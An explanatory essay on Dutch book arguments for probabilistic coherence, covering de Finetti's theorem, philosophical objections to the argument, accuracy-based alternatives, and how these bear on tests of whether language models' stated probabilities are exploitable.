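# Is Non-Exploitability the Right Standard of Coherence for AI Systems' Credences?

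## What does it mean for a system's probabilities to be exploitable?

A set of probabilities is exploitable if someone who trades bets at those probabilities can guarantee a profit whatever happens. Philosophers call such a combination of bets a *Dutch book*. The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it in passing in 1926, and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who made it the foundation of a theory of probability. The origin of the name is unclear. Hájek (2009), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, finds the phrase in print by 1955 and regards the usual story about canny Dutch merchants as speculation.

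Since 2024, researchers have applied the same test to large language models, which will give a percentage when asked how likely something is. Freedom from Dutch books is one possible standard for these percentages, but there is a long-running dispute over whether it is a good standard even for people.

### Degrees of belief as betting prices

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is fairly confident of rain might have a credence of 0.8 in it. Under the probability axioms, no credence may be negative, and a proposition that cannot be false must get 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences, a rule called additivity. It follows that the credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. A set of credences is *coherent* if it agrees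 with at least one probability function, which is an assignment of numbers that obeys all the axioms.

We need a way to measure a person's credences before we can ask whether they are coherent. Ramsey considered measuring the intensity of a feeling of conviction, but rejected this because people have hardly any feelings about what they take for granted. Gillies gives an example in *The subjective theory*: when he cuts a slice of bread to eat, he believes very strongly that it will not poison him, but feels nothing in particular about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it, and that offering a bet is a sound way to measure it. He considered betting an ordinary activity, since anyone who sets off for the station is in a sense betting that the train will run.

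De Finetti reached much the same view independently, and his *La prévision* (1937) is the classic statement of it. In Gillies's version of the set-up, a psychologist asks Mr B to name a price for a bet on some event, and only afterwards decides how large the bet will be and which side Mr B must take. If Mr B knew he would be buying, he would name a price below what he thought the bet was worth, and if he knew he would be selling, he would name one above it. Since he doesn't know which he will be doing, his best course is to name his *fair price*, at which he is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs. The betting interpretation identifies his credence with that price.

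The stakes have to be small enough not to hurt the bettor and large enough to make him think. Gillies believes that one can usually find such a level, and reports that de Finetti ran the exercise with his students on Italian football results. Ramsey preferred to measure the stakes in utility, which is how much the agent values an outcome, because people do not value every extra pound equally. In one of his last papers, de Finetti stopped using betting to define probability and instead used rules that score forecasts against what happens.

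### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. On the betting interpretation, the forecaster will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if it does not. If a bettor sells the forecaster both bets, the forecaster pays 1.10 and gets back 1 whether or not it rains, losing 0.10 either way.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
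|---|---|---|
| Forecaster pays for the two bets | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Bet on rain returns | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on no rain returns | 0 | 1 |
| Forecaster's net result | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The forecaster has paid 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. If the two probabilities had added to less than 1, say 0.5 and 0.4, the bettor would instead have bought both bets from the forecaster for 0.90 and collected 1.

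Each bet looks fair to the forecaster on its own. At a credence of 0.6, the rain bet offers a 0.6 chance of gaining 0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing 0.60, for an expected gain of zero. The same calculation at 0.5 shows that the other bet is fair too. The guaranteed loss comes only from holding both. To arrange it, the bettor needs to know only the two credences and that it will either rain or not, so nobody can tell from the book which credence is at fault. Changing the pair to 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.1 and 0.9 would remove the guaranteed loss.

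### De Finetti's theorem

Anyone can check the numbers for two propositions by adding them, but conflicts in larger collections can be harder to spot. De Finetti's theorem covers those collections too. It applies to a finite *event set*, a collection of propositions whose logical relations are known. The possible outcomes are the combinations of true and false that those relations allow. For "rain" and "wind" there are four: both, rain only, wind only, and neither. The forecaster gives one number to each proposition. If a proposition has the number *p*, a bet of size *b* on it has a net payoff to the bettor of *b*(1 − *p*) if the proposition is true and −*bp* if it is false. A negative *b* means that the bettor is selling the bet. A Dutch book is a choice of bet sizes that makes the bettor's total payoff positive in every possible outcome.

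The theorem is then that no Dutch book exists if and only if the numbers extend to a probability function. The numbers extend if each outcome can be given a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that every proposition's number equals the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes the theorem in this form as a test for AI systems. The form is suitable because a test usually covers only some of the propositions that can be built from the outcomes, and a conflict may involve propositions that nobody asked about. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain, 0.6 to wind and 0.2 to rain and wind together. No two of these propositions exclude each other, so the additivity rule does not apply to them directly. Yet no weights fit, because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so rain and wind together must have a weight of at least 0.3. A bettor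 can sell the forecaster the first two bets for 1.30, buy the third for 0.20, and be at least 0.10 ahead whatever the weather.

One half of the theorem is that if the numbers are coherent, no combination of bets guarantees the bettor a gain. Coherent numbers extend to a set of weights on the outcomes, which we can use to average the bettor's gains. The price of each bet equals the probability that these weights give to winning it, so each bet averages zero, and so does any combination of bets. Gains that were positive in every outcome could not average zero. Philosophers call this half the converse Dutch book theorem and credit it to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it separately in 1955.

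Conversely, incoherent probabilities can always be exploited. If they violate additivity, a bettor can buy whichever side of the equation is cheaper and sell the other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports a language model's probabilities for the next day's return on a share, measured in standard deviations. In one set of answers, which the paper describes as particularly incoherent, the model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third exactly, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who bought the two narrow bets and sold the wide one at these prices would take in 0.0334 at the start and keep it whatever the return, since one of the narrow bets would cover any payment due on the wide one.

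A geometric argument covers every other case. Each outcome corresponds to a list of ones and zeros showing which propositions it makes true. For "rain" and "no rain" the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent assignments are the weighted averages of these lists. Here they form the straight line between the two points, and (0.6, 0.5) lies off that line. Whenever a point lies outside the region of coherent assignments, a flat boundary can separate it from the region, and the coefficients of that boundary give the sizes of the bets. In the rain example, this means selling one bet on each proposition.

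Conditional probabilities obey a similar rule. De Finetti treated the probability of a delay given a storm as the price of a bet on a delay that is refunded in full if there is no storm. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to a storm and 0.8 to a delay given a storm. The probability of both a storm and a delay must then be the product of these, 0.4. If the forecaster gives it 0.5, the bettor sells the forecaster a bet on both for 0.50, buys the conditional bet for 0.80, buys 0.8 of a bet on a storm for 0.40, and gains 0.10 whatever happens.

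Whether a system loses "whatever happens" depends on which outcomes count as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that if the axioms demand certainty only about truths of elementary logic, someone can obey them and still face a sure loss, for instance by betting against the claim that nothing is both red and green all over. The problem is smaller with a finite event set, because whoever builds the set also lists the possible outcomes, and a sure loss is a loss in every outcome on that list.

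### From the theorem to a charge of irrationality

The theorem is a piece of mathematics about numbers and payoffs. The Dutch book *argument* is the further claim that a person with incoherent credences is irrational, and it needs more than the theorem. Hájek sets out the steps:

1. An agent's credences match the agent's betting prices.
2. If those prices violate the probability axioms, a Dutch book exists at those prices.
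3. If such a book exists, the agent is open to a loss, come what may, at the hands of a bookmaker.
4. An agent who is open to such a loss is irrational.

The second step is the theorem, and the others are claims about agents. Philosophers have disputed each of these claims, sometimes on the simple ground that a person can decline to bet.

Hájek adds that the argument needs the converse theorem, which many presentations leave out. If coherent people were exploitable too, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to be coherent. He compares this to mortality, which is no reason to keep a given rule, since people eventually die whether or not they keep it.

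### How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure then draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If someone asks the model how likely it is to rain, it generates its answer in the same way, perhaps with some reasoning first and then a "0", a decimal point and a "6".

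The 0.6 in the answer is the model's *stated probability*, which differs from the probability of the token "6" at that point in the text. The token's probability might be 0.99 or 0.3. Researchers sometimes use token probabilities instead, for example by comparing those of "Yes" and "No" as the next word after a question. Sometimes they sample many answers and count how often each occurs. Tests for Dutch books can use numbers from any of these methods, but the methods may give different results.

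*Elicitation* is the whole procedure for getting a number out of a model, including the wording of the prompt, the answer format and the sampling settings. Andrews and Sarkar told each model that it was a probabilistic forecaster and gave it sixty days of returns for a share, without naming the company in most of their tests. They then asked for the probability, to four decimal places, that a future return would fall in a certain range. In their standard procedure, every question went into a fresh *context*, a conversation with no access to the other questions or answers. Sampling can make the same prompt yield different numbers, although in their main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, 95 percent of answers were identical across five repetitions.

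The theorem concerns only a list of numbers and a list of outcomes, so a researcher can treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate what a bettor would have earned, without anyone placing a bet. Andrews and Sarkar read this "profit" as a measure of how far the model's answers conflict. The claim that people would bet at prices matching their credences is a contested psychological one, but with a language model the researcher simply stipulates the prices. This makes the test easy to run and widely applicable. It requires no knowledge of what actually happened, so Andrews and Sarkar could run it on share returns up to ten years ahead. Because the prices are stipulated, however, a Dutch book is a fact only about the model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether those answers correspond to beliefs, and the calculation doesn't show whether the model would accept the bets.

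### Coherence without accuracy

A forecaster can be immune to Dutch books and still forecast very badly. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent. This dogmatist assigns 1 to every proposition that is true in that outcome and 0 to all the others. These credences extend to a probability function that puts all its weight on that outcome, so no Dutch book exists. A sensible bettor would expect to win a great deal from the dogmatist but could not *guarantee* a profit, because the bettor would at best break even if the dogmatist turned out to be right.

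Suppose that, in the rain example, an exploitable forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, while a dogmatist, whom nobody could exploit, gives 1 to rain and 0 to no rain. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If the day stays dry, the exploitable forecaster scores 0.305 and the dogmatist scores 1, the worst score possible. If it rains, the dogmatist does better, scoring 0 against 0.205. But if both repeated these forecasts daily in a place where it rains one day in ten, the exploitable forecaster would average about 0.3 and the dogmatist 0.9.

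## Does openness to a sure loss show that beliefs are irrational?

A forecaster who is open to a sure loss may still be far more accurate than one who is not. And, as Hájek observes, a sure loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. So credences can have worse faults than openness to a sure loss, and some philosophers doubt that it is a fault at all.

Critics have attacked all three claims about agents that the Dutch book argument adds to the theorem. The argument concerns ideal rationality, the standard for an agent who sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. Someone who knew that it would rain could win money from almost anybody, coherent or not, but only because it was going to rain. The agent loses a Dutch book in every outcome, so it could in principle discover the loss by reasoning alone. That is why a Dutch book looks like evidence of a fault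 in the credences themselves, whereas an ordinary lost bet may show only ignorance or bad luck.

### Declining to bet

The simplest objection is that clever bettors are rare, and an agent who meets one can refuse to trade. Hájek notes that a visitor to Venice might die painfully there, which cannot happen to someone who never goes, yet few people would cancel a holiday for that reason. How much a possible bad outcome matters depends on how likely it is. An agent may correctly believe that nobody nearby is looking for Dutch books, and the probability axioms allow that belief.

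One way round this is to imagine an agent who has to bet. In a version by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, which Susan Vineberg describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent must post prices and an opponent then chooses the size and direction of every bet. They argue that if incoherence is irrational there, it is irrational in general. But the opponent might choose the direction that gives the agent a profit, or might miss a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss because finding it depends on very complicated logic. Coherent prices are clearly prudent only if the opponent is also competent and trying to win.

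The best price to post may differ from the agent's credence. Suppose she must price a bet that pays 1 if a mathematical statement is true, and she knows that the statement is either logically true or logically false, but not which. If she posts 0.5, an opponent who knows the answer will buy the bet from her if the statement is true and sell it to her if it is false, so she loses 0.50 either way. If she posts 1 or 0, she has a chance of being right and losing nothing. Yet a credence of 0.5 may reflect her evidence far better than certainty would.

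A practical defect is also different from an *epistemic* one, meaning a defect in beliefs considered as beliefs. Hájek reports an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a police force tortures anyone whose credences break the probability axioms. Incoherence would then be very imprudent, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with the victims' view of the world. Similarly, a bettor's ability to take money from people with incoherent credences does not seem to show that their view of the world is defective.

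### The book as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders reply that the loss merely illustrates the fault in the beliefs. Ramsey's remark about Dutch books supports this reading. He wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he called absurd. Only then did he add that a cunning bettor could make a book against them. Brian Skyrms revived this idea in the 1980s, treating the laws of probability as conditions for valuing a betting arrangement the same way however it is described. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault *divided-mind inconsistency*, which means giving two different values to the same thing at the same time.

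The clearest cases involve additivity. In Andrews and Sarkar's share-return example, the language model put a higher price on the wide bet than on the two narrow bets together, although the pair pays out in the same circumstances. On Armendt's account, objections about missing bettors and refused bets apply only to the betting story, not to the inconsistency of valuing the same payout in two ways. He allows that this fault may be slight, or understandable in a complicated situation, and that a large enough reward might make it worth tolerating.

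It is less clear that every violation of the axioms involves giving one thing two values. Vineberg considers someone who is not fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they never heard that it was proved. If they sell for 0.9 a bet that pays 1 if the theorem is true, the buyer is sure to profit, but the seller has not obviously given one thing two values. For simple tautologies, Armendt answers that a bet that pays 1 if it either rains or doesn't rain is just a gift of 1, so anyone who prices it at 0.9 has given the same gift two values. This answer is harder to accept for Fermat's Last Theorem, where seeing that the bet is a gift would take years of mathematical training.

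In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen rejects the attempt to locate the inconsistency in preferences, because it requires betting preferences to be part of what a belief is. If we can imagine someone who strongly believes *P* but gives too little credence to "*P* or *Q*", he sees no reason why we could not also imagine someone who strongly believes *P* but has no matching preference for a prize if *P* is true. In both cases, the person lacks a mental state that ought to go with the belief. He also imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them thought *P* more likely than "*P* or *Q*", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, even though it had no preferences that could be inconsistent.

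Christensen instead treats the link between beliefs and bets as one of justification. A credence of 2/3 *sanctions as fair* a bet at two to one, meaning that someone with that credence should, other things being equal, judge the bet fair, whether or not they would ever take it. If a bettor can work out from a set of odds alone how to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with those odds. If one set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds as fair, something is wrong with the beliefs. Because anyone could find this defect without looking at the world, Christensen regards it as internal to the beliefs, like a contradiction between things a person believes outright. He presents this as intuitive support for the probability axioms and expressly denies that it is a conclusive proof.

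Patrick Maher and others doubt that such arguments avoid relying on preferences. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had offered a similar argument, in which credences are the odds that an agent considers fair. They explained fairness through a basic notion of advantage that was supposed to involve no preferences. Vineberg reports Maher's argument that this explanation fails, and agrees that it is hard to say what makes a bet fair without saying what its payoffs are worth to someone. She extends the criticism to Christensen. Two bets may each be fair without being fair together, for example when losing both would be more than twice as bad for the agent as losing one. In 2004 Christensen therefore restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every unit of it equally. He reasoned that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone.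 Vineberg objects that he has found a fault only in the combination of those beliefs with those preferences, and that the same beliefs might do no harm when combined with different preferences.

Anna Mahtani has since tried to bring the argument closer to ordinary logic in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Mahtani likewise counts an agent as incoherent if the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. This definition supports the arguments for the probability axioms, but not a well-known argument, based on sure loss over time, that people should defer to their own future credences.

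Vineberg concludes that if an agent uses its credences in the usual way to value bets by their expected payoff, then incoherent credences make each bet in some collection look fair even though the collection is certain to lose. She calls this an evaluative defect. The defect doesn't depend on whether there are any bettors or whether the agent would agree to trade, but it exists only if the agent uses its credences to value things. She finds little reason to think that every degree of belief must be used this way.

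### Guaranteed gains

The forecaster who prices rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.5 is as willing to sell these bets as to buy them. If someone buys both, the forecaster collects 1.10, pays out 1, and gains 0.10 whatever the weather. Reversing every bet in any Dutch book gives the agent a sure gain in the same way. Hájek uses this to construct a parallel "Czech book" argument. Incoherent agents are open to sure gains at their fair prices and coherent agents are not, so, by the same reasoning, everyone should be incoherent. Unless something distinguishes the two arguments, they cancel out.

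Hájek repairs the original argument by considering all the bets that an agent finds fair or favourable, rather than only those it finds exactly fair. A coherent forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain will pay up to 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and up to 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. If someone offers the first for 0.55 and the second for 0.35, the forecaster will buy both, paying 0.90 for a certain return of 1. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, so incoherence no longer offers any special advantage.

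Nothing similar happens with losses, because the averaging argument behind the converse theorem covers favourable bets as well as fair ones. If a coherent forecaster finds every bet in a collection acceptable, that collection is not certain to lose. An incoherent forecaster can still face a certain loss, because the bets in the original Dutch book remain acceptable. The repair therefore restores the difference between coherent and incoherent forecasters, although which of them makes money still depends on the bets other people offer.

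### Bets that are acceptable only separately

The argument adds up the prices of several bets to show that someone who violates additivity will lose. This assumes that a collection of bets is worth the sum of the values of the individual bets, which Hájek calls the *package principle*. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person can reject this principle without being inconsistent.

Armendt illustrates the objection with someone who has $2 and needs to get home. The bus costs $1, but he would rather take a cab for $6. He is glad to risk $1 for a chance to win $6 if a fair die shows a six, since he can still take the bus if he loses. He would accept the same terms on a five. But he won't take both bets, because he would then have a two-in-three chance of losing both dollars and having to walk. He can value the pair the same as a single bet on "five or six", and so avoid giving the same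 thing two different values. He just doesn't accept that the pair's value is the sum of the two bets' separate values.

The usual reply is to measure the payoffs in utility. If the man loses the second dollar, he also has to walk home, so the bets are less similar in utility than in price. Armendt adds that someone who still gives extra weight to combined losses should also refuse to double the stake on a single bet at the same odds. That person rejects an assumption made before the Dutch book argument starts, that the strength of a belief does not vary with the amount at stake. Rejecting it means giving up the Bayesian picture of degrees of belief.

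Armendt admits that this reply deals only with people who value a pair of bets at less than the sum of its parts. Someone might also value the pair at more, as when a customer willingly pays more for one broad insurance policy than two narrow ones would cost together. Stable odds do not rule that out, and Armendt's only defence is that such cases are not common enough to make the betting story useless.

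Measuring payoffs in utility also raises a problem. The usual way to define utility, which again goes back to Ramsey, is to prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules behaves like an expected utility maximiser with one probability function and one utility function. Hájek notes that this result would already provide an argument for obeying the probability axioms, leaving little need for the Dutch book. Using utility also leaves some problems unsolved. Hájek imagines a man who is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but who knows that she hates him betting on politics. Betting on Labour lowers his confidence that she is in a good mood. Defenders of the argument cannot simply set such cases aside, because a person might violate the axioms only in these cases.

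### Agents who do not bet at their credences

Brian Hedden's *Incoherence without Exploitability* (2013) argues against the premise that credences match betting prices. Hedden holds that an agent should value actions by the ordinary rule of expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by the agent's credence in that result and adding the products. He sees no reason to suspend this rule when the credences are incoherent.

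Under this rule, our forecaster, whose credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, will not pay 0.60 for the bet on rain. Someone who buys that bet at price *q* gains 1 − *q* if it rains and loses *q* if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected gain is therefore 0.6(1 − *q*) − 0.5*q*, which is zero when *q* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. The same calculation for the bet on no rain gives 0.5/1.1, or about 0.455. These break-even prices add up to exactly 1, so no one can make a book from the two bets, even though the forecaster is incoherent. The standard argument arrives at a price of 0.60 only by assuming that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what it was meant to prove.

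Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, work out which incoherent agents escape in this way. The break-even price of any proposition is its credence divided by the sum of the credences in it and its negation. An agent is safe if and only if these prices obey the probability axioms. Many incoherent agents fail this test. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and someone gives a credence of 1/3 to each outcome and 1/2 to each pair of outcomes. The negation of one outcome is the pair of the other two, so the break-even price of each outcome is 1/3 divided by 5/6, or 0.4. A bettor who sells this person bets on all three outcomes will collect 1.20 and pay out 1.

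Safety under this rule has little to do with how sensible the credences are. Wroński and Godziszewski describe an agent who has a credence of −3 in a certainty and avoids every Dutch book, and a fairly ordinary agent who has credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 in three exclusive outcomes and does not. The second agent's credences in each proposition and its negation add up to 1, so its break-even prices are the same as its credences. Pruss has developed a different method of valuing bets that also avoids all Dutch books for inconsistent credences that satisfy certain axioms. So the claim that incoherent agents will accept losing bets always depends on how they turn credences into prices.

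Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, offers two replies. The more modest one is that rationality permits both Hedden's rule and matching prices to credences. Intuition favours Hedden's rule when someone has a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation, since it would be rash to pay £98 for a chance to win £100. But suppose that Dima has a credence of 0.01 in rain, Esther has 0.99, and both have zero credence that it will stay dry. Hedden's rule requires both of them to pay anything up to £100 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains. Pettigrew thinks that Dima could reasonably refuse to pay £99 because she considers rain very unlikely. If matching prices to credences is at least permissible, then incoherent credences permit a sure loss, which he thinks is enough to make them irrational.

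His other reply accepts Hedden's rule and finds a different fault. One option *dominates* another if it turns out better in every possible outcome. A Dutch book is bad because refusing all of its bets dominates accepting them, and an agent can choose a dominated option without making any bets. Pettigrew uses Hedden's own example of an incoherent agent who escapes exploitation. There are three possible outcomes. The agent gives 0.7 to the first, nothing to "second or third", 0.8 to "first or second", and nothing to the third. The break-even prices are then 1 for the first outcome and for "first or second", and 0 for the other two propositions, so they fit a probability function that is certain of the first outcome. Now the agent must choose between two options:

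| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Expected utility for this agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 54.6 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 59.2 |

The agent prefers option B even though option A is better in every outcome. Option A has one payoff in the first outcome and another in the rest, so the agent values it using the credences 0.7 and 0. Option B has the same payoff in the first two outcomes, so valuing it involves the credence of 0.8 instead.

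Our forecaster has a similar problem. Suppose one option pays 10 whatever happens, and another pays 9.60 if it rains and 9.50 if it does not. If the forecaster gives a credence of 1 to certainties, the first option has an expected value of 10, and the second has an expected value of 0.6 × 9.60 + 0.5 × 9.50, which is 10.51. The forecaster will choose the second option and end up worse off in any weather, even though it is safe from a book on rain and no rain.

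Pettigrew proves that a follower of Hedden's rule always ranks a dominating option above the one it dominates if and only if the agent's credences are a probability function multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. To show that the constant should be exactly 1, he has to go back to the judgement that Dima may refuse the bet. That step is less secure, but it matters little because an agent whose credences are all 0.8 times a probability function ranks every option exactly as the probability function would, and Wroński and Godziszewski regard using 1 to represent certainty as a convention.

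Hedden's rule also gives an incoherent agent conflicting instructions. Pettigrew describes someone who has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but only 0.2 in each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 in each of "no rain with wind" and "no rain without wind". He must pay £4 for one of two bets. One returns £10 if it rains, and the other returns £10 if it doesn't. If he considers only whether it will rain, the bet on rain has an expected gain of £2 and the bet against rain has an expected gain of zero. If he also considers the wind, these values are reversed. Pettigrew concludes that the rule can permit choices but never require them. Hedden concludes that the credences are irrational. He therefore objects to one argument for coherence but agrees that at least some incoherent credences are irrational.

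### Different prices for buying and selling

All of these arguments assume that an agent has a single fair price for each bet. But many people would pay up to 0.50 for a bet on rain, would sell one for 0.70 or more, and would do neither at prices in between. They may have no more exact opinion. We can represent their opinion with an *interval credence* from 0.5 to 0.7, which runs from the highest price at which they would buy to the lowest at which they would sell. The standard account is the statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

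Such an agent can avoid sure loss without having a precise probability function. For a finite event set, no Dutch book exists if at least one probability function fits inside all of the agent's intervals. According to that function, buying at or below the bottom of an interval, or selling at or above the top, has an expected gain of zero or more, so no collection of these trades can lose in every outcome. An agent with an interval of 0.5 to 0.7 for rain and 0.3 to 0.5 for no rain will pay at most 0.80 for the two bets together and will want at least 1.20 to sell them. But an agent with intervals would still face a sure loss of 0.10 if it were willing to buy these bets at 0.6 and 0.5, because it would pay 1.10 for a return of 1, however high its selling prices were.

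This weakens the original conclusion considerably. Avoiding a sure loss requires that some probability function be compatible with the agent's prices, but it doesn't require the agent to choose one. To show that credences must be precise, we need another argument, such as the one Adam Elga offered in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), in which an agent passes up a sure gain.

In Elga's example, someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition *H* in quick succession. The first loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false, while the second wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false. Together they pay $5 whether or not *H* is true. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming and learns nothing about *H* in between. Elga claims that no rational agent who cares only about the money would reject both. An agent with a precise credence in *H* will never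 reject both, because the first bet is favourable at any credence below 0.6 and the second at any credence above 0.4. But if the agent's interval for *H* runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the first bet ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of the second from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. On the usual rules for interval credences, the agent may reject either bet, and so may reject both.

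One reply is that the agent can consider the two bets together, see that the pair is worth $5 at every probability in the interval, and resolve at the start to take both. Elga objects that once the agent has turned down the first bet, it faces the same choice, with the same possible payoffs, as an agent that was never offered the first bet. It would be odd if only one of them had to accept the second bet.

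A defender of intervals can grant this and say that we should judge the rationality of each decision as the agent makes it. Turning down each bet was permissible, and although the agent missed $5, it never chose to throw the money away. This reply seems reasonable, but it has consequences for the Dutch book argument, which also treats an agent as irrational because of a combination of individually acceptable bets. Anyone who relies on this reply has to say, with Armendt, that the incoherent agent's fault lies in how it values bets at a single moment, and cannot use the losses from a series of trades to show that the agent is irrational.

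### What the objections mean for prices taken from a language model

In tests such as Andrews and Sarkar's, the researcher stipulates the prices, so the objection that real agents can refuse to bet does not affect the calculation. But the calculation also does not show that the model loses anything by being incoherent. If the result reveals a fault, it must be something like the inconsistency that Armendt and Christensen describe. Armendt's version applies only if the model uses its stated probabilities to value options, which researchers have to test separately. Christensen's applies even if the model has no preferences, but only if the stated probabilities express credences.

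Hájek's parity objection affects how we should interpret the bettor's "profit", which is positive because the researcher chooses the direction of each bet to suit the bettor. If the bettor reversed every bet in the share-return example, the model would gain 0.0334. The figure is therefore not a forecast of what the model would lose in a market.

Schick's objection has less force here because the researcher stipulates that every unit of money counts equally, and the model has no needs that would make some units worth more than others. But the researcher has then stipulated the package principle too. A model that answers each question in a fresh context never evaluates the two narrow bets together, so it has not judged the pair to be a good purchase.

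Hedden's objection matters most for tests that use a model's probabilities for a proposition and its negation. If the stated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the usual calculation gives a profit of 0.10 and Hedden's rule gives none. Dividing each answer by the sum of the two before the test has the same effect as applying his rule, and it removes the conflict from the data. The objection affects tests of additivity less. If a model's probabilities for a return inside and outside each range add up to 1, the break-even prices equal the stated probabilities, and the bettor still gains 0.0334. To check whether they add up to 1, the researcher has to ask about the negations as well.

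Interval credences raise a different difficulty. Andrews and Sarkar asked for a single number, and a model that gives one has not shown that it would both buy and sell at that price. Suppose each answer is the middle of an interval, so that the bettor must pay slightly more than the stated probability to buy and accept slightly less to sell. The book on share returns involves three bets, so a margin of just over 0.011 on either side of each answer would eliminate the profit. The forecaster with 0.6 and 0.5 would need a margin of 0.05. A researcher who asked for separate buying and selling prices could distinguish a model with imprecise opinions from one whose answers no probability function can fit.

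## Can incoherent credences be faulted without appeal to bets?

In 1979 the philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected that the prospect of losing money has no bearing on whether someone's beliefs are true. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, quotes their objection and tries to meet it with the accuracy argument, which doesn't rely on bets. He argues that for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set, about the same propositions, that is sure to be closer to the truth. The coherent set is then said to *dominate* the incoherent one in accuracy.

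The mathematics comes from a game that de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage developed in the 1970s. A player receives a dollar for stating a number for each of several propositions, and later repays part of it according to the squared gaps between those numbers and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). If the numbers are incoherent, some coherent set of numbers would have led to a smaller repayment whichever propositions are true. The penalty in this game is money, but Joyce treats it as a measure of inaccuracy because he takes a credence to be an estimate of a truth value. An estimate is better the closer it is to the true value, whereas a guess is either right or wrong. If a baseball player gets five hits, three was a better estimate than two, though both were wrong as guesses.

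### The rain forecast again

Our forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. If it rains, the errors are 0.4 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.41. If it stays dry, the errors are 0.6 and 0.5, and the total is 0.61. (The Brier score is the average, so it is half of each figure.) Taking 0.05 off both probabilities improves the score in either case:

| Probabilities for rain and no rain | Summed squared error if it rains | Summed squared error if it stays dry |
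|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

A coherent forecast has a lower error than the original whether or not it rains only if its probability of rain lies between about 0.547 and 0.552. Changing the forecast to 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, for example, would prevent the Dutch book but raise the error on a dry day to 0.72.

### Why a better set always exists

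In the geometric picture of de Finetti's theorem, the coherent forecasts for rain and no rain form the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.5) is its *projection*, (0.55, 0.45). A forecast's summed squared error is its squared distance from the end of the line that represents the actual outcome. Because the shortest path from the original forecast to the line meets it at a right angle, Pythagoras' theorem applies. Whether or not it rains, the original forecast's error therefore exceeds the projection's by the squared length of that path, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

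With more propositions, the coherent region may have corners and faces, but it never curves inwards. The angle at the projection, between the original forecast and any possible outcome, is therefore at least a right angle. If *q* is the incoherent forecast, *q*\* its projection and *w* any outcome, then

|*q*\* − *w*|² ≤ |*q* − *w*|² − |*q* − *q*\*|².

For the forecaster who gave 0.7 to rain, 0.6 to wind and 0.2 to both, the projection is roughly 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233. Moving to these credences lowers the summed squared error by about 0.003 if there is rain, wind or both, and by 0.07 if there is neither.

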